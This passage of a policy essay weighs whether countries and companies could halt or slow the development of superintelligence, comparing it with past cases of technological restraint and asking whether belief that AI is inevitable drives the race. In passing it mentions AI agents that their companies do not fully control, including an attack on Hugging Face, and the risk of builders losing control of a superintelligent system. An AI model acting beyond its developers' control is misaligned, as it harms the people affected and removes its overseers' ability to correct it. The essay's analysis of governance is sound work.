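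Most of what is bought with money invested in AI would still be useful under a limit on new models, because data centres can serve customers with existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI. The limit would mainly hurt investors who had paid for growth that it prevented, and they would lobby hard against it.

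Grace thinks people treat the incentive to build AI as if it were infinite and no drawback or rule could outweigh it. One of her counterexamples is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s. But those who would lose most from a limit on AI include some of the world's richest companies, whereas the patients who lost most from the trial ban had no say in it.

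### Advantage over rivals

Arms treaties usually cover particular weapons, while AI could be useful in nearly every part of an army and an economy. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine. *Engines of power* lists the traits that general-purpose technologies like these share: they have uses almost everywhere, keep improving, and work well with other technologies. A country that gave up AI would therefore give up possible uses throughout its economy as well as its army.

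The comparison with electricity is also a reason not to panic about being slightly behind. After the first power stations opened, American factories took about four decades to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors. If armies and businesses also need years to reorganise around AI, a country that trails by six months may lose little. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the related point that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

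AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence could be an exception, because whoever built it first might gain a lasting advantage. In that case, AI would no longer be much like electricity. Opponents of a limit sometimes combine, in one argument, the everyday usefulness of today's AI and the decisive power of a system that nobody has built. A limit on superintelligence would forgo that power but leave most of today's usefulness intact.

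### Whether anyone could check

Some nuclear equipment, such as a heavy-water reactor, can be a sign that a state may want bombs, but AI has no equivalent sign. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A finished model is a file, so copying it is much easier than shipping centrifuges. AI Frontiers adds that AI has no scarce, indispensable material equivalent to enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and better methods reduce the number needed.

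The sceptic worries most about research. A nuclear test is nearly impossible to hide, even underground, but a better algorithm leaves no physical trace, and a forbidden training run can look like ordinary cloud computing.

The best answer so far needs no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. They could question staff and read messages, code and records of how the company used its chips. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. To find projects hidden elsewhere, the two governments would rely on chip counts, satellite images and power records.

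Such inspectors would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets leak anyway, through spies and through employees who change jobs. That will not reassure the country in the lead, which may hope to stop the leaks.

Inspection works best against long projects, because inspectors can catch a cheat at any time before the project finishes. If they had a 10 percent chance each month of noticing a hidden project, they would have a 72 percent chance of catching one that ran for a year, but only a 27 percent chance of catching one that finished in three months. Inspection therefore gets weaker if better methods let cheats finish sooner.

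### Small steps and no obvious line

Maas, who collected the cases of restraint mentioned earlier, thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long programme to develop and produced nothing profitable in the meantime. Each AI model, by contrast, earns money and is only somewhat better than the last, so a developer that intends to stop before the dangerous one has a reason to build every model before it. The sceptic adds that no level of intelligence is clearly enough, whereas a bomb can be big enough for any military purpose. Models' abilities are also uneven, so a model might cross a danger threshold on one test and look fairly safe on another.

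An arbitrary limit can work if people can measure whether it has been crossed. Nuclear explosions can be almost any size, but in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty took effect 16 years later, and for most of that time both countries had said they would respect the limit.

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) proposed limits on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model and on how fast the model may run. He estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 10^25 operations to train, and he wanted development to stop not far beyond the best systems of the time. Developers have since gone well past those systems. Enforcing his limit now would mean withdrawing products that people rely on, which is much harder than forbidding products that don't exist.

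natezsharpe would have governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a joint pause. Anthropic tried something similar for itself, and its danger thresholds turned out to be too vague to settle whether a model had crossed them.

### Substitutes

The United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, and the nuclear powers tested underground once they stopped testing in the atmosphere. A country that gave up superintelligence would have nothing else that could do the same job.

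Aguirre replies that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from weaker AI. Another of Aguirre's proposals, as natezsharpe describes it, is to build AI that is autonomous, general or highly intelligent, but not all three at once. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but only predicts the shapes of proteins. A self-driving car is intelligent and autonomous. A chatbot is intelligent and general but does not pursue plans of its own.

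This is a good reply for much of medicine and science, where people often want a particular result and don't need a general mind to get it. It is weaker for business, because companies increasingly sell agents that combine all three qualities to some degree, and customers want to hand over whole tasks. It would also do little to reassure a government whose rival had general AI.

### Disputed and future harms

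Anyone can understand what a nuclear bomb does, and Hiroshima had demonstrated it long before any treaty limited such weapons. A treaty on superintelligence would have to come before any comparable demonstration. The sceptic considers this the main problem, since there may be no clear warning until it is too late. Experts also disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think superintelligence is fairly close and very dangerous, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, disputes both claims.

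People have sometimes acted before anyone was hurt, however. Biologists paused recombinant DNA work because of a danger that nobody had observed, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols seven years before scientists announced the ozone hole. A demonstration of a technology's power can also lead rivals to develop it faster. Soviet leaders saw how powerful the bomb was at Hiroshima and sped up their own programme. The first treaty to restrict nuclear tests came 18 years after the bombing. A frightening display of what AI can do might likewise attract new competitors.

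AI agents have already caused smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. These are good evidence that companies don't fully control their agents, but they cannot settle whether a much more capable system would cause a catastrophe.

### Features that make AI easier to hold back

Training a frontier AI model takes far more than the small laboratory He Jiankui used to edit embryos or the balloons Make Sunsets used for solar geoengineering. It requires scarce chips in data centres that satellites can see, and nearly all of the few companies that can do it are in the United States or China. A secret project would also need many skilled people, any of whom might reveal it, as defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

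AI's danger to its own builder, which made holding back worthwhile in some of the race models, may be the feature that most favors restraint. Grace argues that no deep economic force pushes people to build a machine that ruins its owner, just as none pushes them to build a useless one. She accepts that someone might build one by mistake. This exception is serious because the danger deters only people who believe in it, and a developer that wrongly expects to stay in control will see a valuable product.

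### When competition forces adoption

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, published a theory in 2015 of how competition can take away choices about technology. He restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Critics of determinism had argued that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until another group uses it to become richer or stronger, at which point the first group must adopt it too or fall behind.

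Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms and most foreign contact for more than 200 years, but could do so only while stronger countries left Japan alone. He goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology, since villagers and local lords kept thousands of matchlock guns. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships to demand trade, and promised to come back with more. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and the new one set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

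Competition forces a group to adopt a technology, on this account, only if four conditions hold:

1. Some other group uses the technology.
2. Using it gives that group an advantage in wealth or military power.
3. The advantage puts real pressure on those who abstain, for instance through war, threats or trade.
4. The adopter can survive its own success. In his thesis, Dafoe placed environmental limits above military and economic competition, because a society can outcompete its neighbours and still fail to sustain itself.

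Ordinary AI meets all four conditions fairly well among companies. Competitors already use it, it helps them make money, and customers can switch quickly.

The pressure on states is less certain. Dafoe notes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, and nobody could open up a nuclear-armed country today by sending a few warships. But national security still matters a great deal in politics. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology because they fear attack or coercion. Their argument mostly concerns technology that already exists in another country, so it applies better to a state copying AI than to one inventing it.

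Superintelligence does not yet meet the first condition because nobody has it, whereas Japan's rulers could see Perry's ships. If every capable developer stopped under an agreement, nobody would have a superintelligence for the others to match. Leaders may still race because they expect a rival to build one. Dafoe allows for this through "vicarious selection", in which people respond to simulated competition, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel before anyone flies it. But leaders have no comparable way to test whether their model of the rival is accurate.

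The dispute about AI risk is largely about the fourth condition. If the first builder of superintelligence loses control of it, the builder has not benefited from getting there first. Dafoe's theory therefore supports the claim that a company cannot ignore ordinary AI for long, but gives much less support to the claim that someone must build superintelligence. The theory also explains long-run patterns better than it explains when changes happen. Japan, for example, held out for two centuries, partly because the sea protected it.

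### Scoring AI against five earlier technologies

natezsharpe lists five cases of restraint. Three have appeared already: biological weapons, atmospheric nuclear tests and recombinant DNA. The other two are nuclear weapons in orbit, which a 1967 treaty bans, and human cloning, which many countries banned after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. In the table, 2 means that a feature makes restraint easier, 1 means that its effect is mixed, and 0 means that it makes restraint harder. The scores are rough judgements, based partly on natezsharpe's comments.

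| Feature | Biological weapons | Atmospheric nuclear tests | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little money at stake | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Little advantage over rivals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Easy to check | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear line to stop at | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Good substitutes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
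| Harm already evident | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few who could build it | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Danger to the builder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Some of these scores are debatable. natezsharpe thinks nuclear-armed satellites are relatively easy to detect, but tracking a satellite is easier than telling what is inside it. AI's score of 2 for danger to the builder is justified only if the warnings about losing control are right.

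AI scores lower than all five technologies on money, advantage over rivals and a clear line. No other technology in the table scores higher than AI on having few builders or on the danger to those builders. Recombinant DNA scores no higher than AI on five of the eight features, yet biologists paused the riskiest experiments for seven months.

Adding up the columns would be misleading, because one feature can outweigh the rest. Biological weapons score well on money, substitutes and evident harm, but the lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat for nearly two decades.

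### Stopping and slowing

Several of these differences matter much more for stopping AI permanently than for slowing it down. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a benefit loses about 5 percent of its value if it comes one year late, 39 percent if it comes ten years late, and all of it if it never comes. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread AI development over "maybe a decade or so". For investors who want a 15 percent annual return, a benefit that came ten years late would lose 75 percent of its value, so they might resist such a plan almost as strongly as a ban.

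The lack of substitutes is also mainly a problem for a permanent ban, since existing models can meet many needs during a temporary slowdown. The same is true of undetected cheating. One successful secret project could defeat a ban on superintelligence, but a slowdown that someone breaks after five years has still gained five years.

A slowdown can also use a cruder limit. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. Suppose total power may grow by 10 percent a year, and each year's new chips do 40 percent more work per watt than the previous year's. Computing capacity could then grow by at most 54 percent a year. At the pace reported in 2026, it doubles every seven months, and so more than triples each year.

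A slowdown is in one way harder to police than a complete halt, because inspectors have to judge whether a training run is too large or serves a forbidden purpose, whereas under a halt any large run is a violation. Military advantage is a problem for both approaches unless the main rivals take part and their relative positions stay roughly the same.

### What an analogy can establish

A single case, such as recombinant DNA, refutes the claim that people never hold back a valuable technology, even if that case differs greatly from AI. But estimating the probability that people will hold back AI requires a set of similar technologies and a count of how many were held back, and the estimate depends on which set AI belongs to.

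If natezsharpe's list is taken at face value, all five technologies on it were held back, but natezsharpe chose them as examples of restraint. The steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer all spread around the world. AI is dangerous like the technologies in the first group and general-purpose like those in the second. As natezsharpe notes, many of the successful agreements date from about 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good period for them.

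Counting only the past technologies most like AI doesn't solve the problem, because none was at once as profitable, as widely useful to armies, as hard for newcomers to build and as dangerous to its own maker. With no comparable cases to count, anyone estimating the probability that AI will be held back has to rely on evidence about AI itself.

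## Whether belief in inevitability drives the race

Some of the evidence specific to AI is what developers and governments expect of one another. If each builds mainly because it thinks the others will, the claim that someone will build advanced AI anyway could be true largely because people believe it.

### How a belief can make itself true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He gave the example of a sound bank ruined by a rumour that it cannot pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, which leaves the bank unable to pay, and whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof. Merton gave a similar account of two nations that believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the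 growing stockpiles help to bring on the war.

For AI, the process would go like this:

1. Developer A expects developer B to build a dangerous system, so A starts building one.
2. B would have held back, but it sees A building and does the same.
3. A cites B's project as proof that B was always going to build, and B says the same about A.

The second step requires a developer that would hold back if it expected others to. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a developer should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose two developers are each 70 percent sure that the other will hold back, and a false report lowers both estimates to 60 percent. Both now race, and each sees the other race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same report would change nothing, because both were going to race anyway.

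With more developers, one company's decision can determine whether the rest stop. Suppose there are five companies. Two will stop if at least one other company has stopped, and the remaining three need two, three and four others to have stopped. If everyone expects a general halt, all five stop, and if everyone expects a race, nobody goes first. But if one of the first two stops regardless of what the others do, the other follows, then the third, and eventually the last two. If the company that needed two others refuses to stop under any conditions, however, only the first two stop.

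If a rival has a 20 percent chance of building when it expects others to hold back and a 95 percent chance when it expects them to race, expectations cause most of the race. If the first probability is 90 percent instead, the rival will probably build either way, so the belief that it will build is simply accurate. Seeing a rival build during a race is evidence about the second probability but almost none about the first.

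### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Germany did start a project, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the work continued on a small scale. The Americans did not know this and built up their own bomb program, the Manhattan Project.

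The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how far German nuclear research had progressed. In November 1944 it captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near making an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued and tested its first bomb eight months later.

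Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the project from Britain, left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. He had doubted for some time that his work was justified, but according to the biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat*, he had stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

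Many of his colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany. *Rotblat Account* gives the reasons they offered for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and wanted to debate its future only after the war. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

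His departure could hardly have influenced them, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons. He agreed to say instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His case is therefore a poor test of whether one person's refusal can influence others.

Germany never built an atomic bomb, but the fear that it would helped start a race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign of secret weapons work and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. By the end, the American project was not directed only at Germany. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran it, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

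Somebody would probably have built an atomic bomb eventually, since the discovery of fission was public and several countries had the necessary physicists. But the United States spent about $2 billion on the project, and it is hard to imagine Congress paying that much in peacetime for an unproven idea. The mistaken fear of a German bomb therefore probably brought the American one forward by years. By the time the Alsos mission discovered the mistake, the people in charge had other reasons to finish.

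### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, made some of the highest estimates. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

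American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. Historians now think the true number was about four, fewer than the United States had.

The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the first of them in late 1962, and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then greatly expanded its force at home. By about 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States, so the gap that Kennedy had warned of now existed. Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that better information about Soviet plans would have let the United States build a smaller force, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

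Both countries would have built long-range missiles without the false estimates. The United States had begun work on its submarine missile in 1956, before Sputnik, and Khrushchev saw missiles as a cheap substitute for a large army. Belief in a missile gap probably changed how many they built and how fast. As with the atomic bomb, the correction came too late to undo the decision. Most American missiles went into service after satellites had shown there was no gap.

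For AI, the two cases suggest that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race between actors who already have some interest in the technology. They give much less support to the idea that such a belief can start a race on its own.

### Cooperation and resignation in experiments

Laboratory experiments can more easily test whether people hold back when they expect others to. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr gave students in groups of four 20 tokens each. Students earned one point for each token they kept. Each token they put into a common project gave all four members 0.4 points, so the giver lost 0.6 points but the group gained overall. Each student ended with 32 points if everyone gave everything, and 20 if nobody gave anything.

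Each student wrote down how much they would give for every possible average gift by the other three. These answers could determine real payments. Of the 44 students:

- 22 gave more when the others gave more, though most of them gave somewhat less than the others did.
- 13 gave nothing, whatever the others gave.
- 6 raised their gifts up to a point and then lowered them.
- 3 followed no clear pattern.

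In monetary terms, the game was a prisoner's dilemma, so students always earned the most by keeping every token. Half of them still preferred to match the others, presumably because they cared about fairness. Such people's choices depend on what they expect others to do, even when the payoffs seem to give no reason for trust.

The 13 who gave nothing are the problem. If 30 percent of AI developers were like them, the chance that a random group of five would include none is 0.7^5, or 17 percent. With two states, it would be 49 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the heads of AI companies aren't chosen at random and may be more competitive than students, or more aware of the danger.

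Expectations that others will cooperate can also fade. In a 2010 study of 140 people by Fischbacher and Gächter, contributions to a shared pool fell over repeated rounds, partly because people gave slightly less than they expected others to give. If everyone gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 20 tokens fall below 7 after five rounds. A shared belief that everyone will show restraint in developing AI may therefore need an agreed minimum or a penalty to sustain it.

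Belief in inevitability might also drive the race by making people like what they expect. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 people different forecasts of who would win. Both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when he seemed more likely to win, including the candidate they opposed, but people without a party did not. In a second study, of about 200 students, a large rise in tuition fees seemed less bad to those who thought it more likely.

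Kristin Laurin found something similar outside the laboratory in 2018. She surveyed people shortly before and after three expected changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's first inauguration. People viewed each change more favourably in the days after it took effect, even though they had already known it was coming. On this evidence, people might accept superintelligence more readily once it exists than while it is only a prediction.

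A small doubt about whether something will happen can reverse the effect. In experiments published in 2012, Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that a restriction was certain to take effect and others that it might not. The first group tended to view the restriction more favorably, while the second resented it more. People who want AI therefore have a reason to call it inevitable instead of very likely, though that may not be why they do so.

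So far the public does not seem resigned to AI being built. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which about 60 percent of respondents supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause on AI development. But people can support a pause without expecting one. Eisikovits points out that Americans once treated smartphones in schools as a fact of life, and then school districts began to ban them. Those bans changed how people used an existing technology, which is easier than preventing a technology's invention.

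Students in these experiments risk a few points or report an attitude. A government has armies, voters and agencies that disagree with one another, and it can spend months bargaining and checking. The results make it plausible that the mechanism affects the individuals who run companies and states, but they can't show how strongly.

### The story of a race with China

Talk of an AI race is older than ChatGPT. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four common stories about AI, including killer robots and mass unemployment, and found that competition between countries was the most common. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even without an actual race, because it could encourage people to cut corners on safety. They also noted that the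 talk reflected real changes, such as China's announced goal of leading the world in AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives some of the evidence. China's main plan for AI does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need.

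Americans have often used the story of a race with China to ask for government money or argue against regulation. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AI version of the Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a bipartisan US consensus that no regulation should make it harder to outcompete China.

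If the inevitability story is a sales pitch, though, the people who tell it are not driven by belief in it. The US government's conduct also raises doubt about whether it believes the story. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which is odd if it thinks it is in a race for its survival. The story may help people argue against regulation more than it affects how fast companies build.

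There is some evidence that the American story reaches China and changes minds there. In July 2025 the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted by Transformer, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is an example of the second step of the mechanism, but it is a single remark.

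AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined how Chinese readers received four Western texts on advanced AI. Threads on one website about *AI 2027*, a scenario that includes a race between the United States and China, drew nearly 200,000 views. Of 61 Chinese sources, 85 percent described the texts without taking a side. The only state-linked source to discuss any of the texts was a think tank, which covered *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper on sabotage described earlier. The ideas are therefore available in China, but there is little public sign that they have changed policy.

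The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, saying the race now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In its account, fear that China would gain a decisive advantage led Washington to restrict chips in 2022, and Huawei is now trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain in China. The restrictions surely made Chinese buyers more eager for domestic chips, but Beijing had already set up a large national chip fund in 2014, so some of this would have happened anyway.

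It is also hard to show that the belief was false to begin with. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that outsiders cannot see how Beijing makes decisions and have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. A government that was racing would have reason to keep quiet about it. Rendall and colleagues claim more cautiously that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold.

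### Companies that watch each other

A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the race to human-level AI is real but mostly among American companies. How belief in inevitability drives the race is easier to trace among these companies, because some of their founders wrote down their reasons.

In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two founded later in 2015, and it shows that the inevitability argument figured in that decision. Transformer reports that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace then left to found Anthropic. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led Google to abandon its caution about its own chatbot.

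Each step increased the competition that the next founders or managers could cite. Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025, according to The Cairo Review, he had become a staunch proponent of winning that race.

Altman's belief about Google was correct, though. In 2014, Google had bought DeepMind, which openly aimed to build human-level AI. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have kept working towards that goal, perhaps more slowly and with fewer public releases. The forecast that someone would try to build advanced AI was accurate, but acting on it still added two strong competitors to the field.

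Google's chatbot, described earlier, gives a rough idea of both probabilities for one company and one decision. Google held it back until a rival released one, so its caution depended on what others did. But OpenAI released ChatGPT without waiting for Google to release a chatbot. Even a company that bases its decisions on what it expects others to do still needs every other company to hold back.

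A prediction can also make itself false, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter believed that competition would stop any company from slowing down alone, so they asked for joint tools. Believing that unilateral restraint is hopeless can make people race or make them want an agreement, probably depending on whether they think an agreement is possible.

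### Telling an accurate forecast from a cause

People who think AI will be built anyway can reply that their prediction no more causes the race than an astronomer's prediction moves a comet. They can add that money, curiosity and military power would push developers forward even if nobody had ever mentioned a race. Developers' behavior during the race cannot refute this, because they would build AI whether these motives or a belief in inevitability drove them.

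The useful evidence comes from times when an actor had reason to expect others to hold back. Suppose someone thinks a rival is equally likely to have a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of building under those conditions. If the rival then builds, that person should raise the probability that the 90 percent figure is right from 50 to 82 percent.

Dates and private records can help too. If Chinese records showed plans for superintelligence from before the American talk of a race, the forecast would look accurate. If they showed officials approving such plans because of American statements, the belief would look like a cause of the race. Historians have this kind of evidence for the missile gap, but they got much of it decades later.

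Researchers could test the effect on opinion now by telling some people that experts consider superintelligence inevitable and others that experts consider it a choice, then comparing support for limits. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 percent, they would need about 1,500 people in each group. A study of AI company staff would reveal more, especially if it measured whether they did something that took effort or carried risk, such as signing a public letter. Even that study would not show what a chief executive or a president would do.

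Merton described a historical test of this kind. Many white trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, so some did break strikes. In some industries, unions began to admit them, and the strikebreaking virtually disappeared. If the exclusion had not been causing the strikebreaking, admitting Black workers should not have ended it.

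He doubted that education alone could break such a circle, because people do not give up a belief just because someone tells them it is false. In his example, the unions changed their behavior. For AI, the equivalent would be a developer or a state that visibly held back, or offered to under inspection, and then watched what its rivals did. The rivals would also have to believe the restraint was real, which the Soviet military apparently did not when the United States gave up biological weapons.
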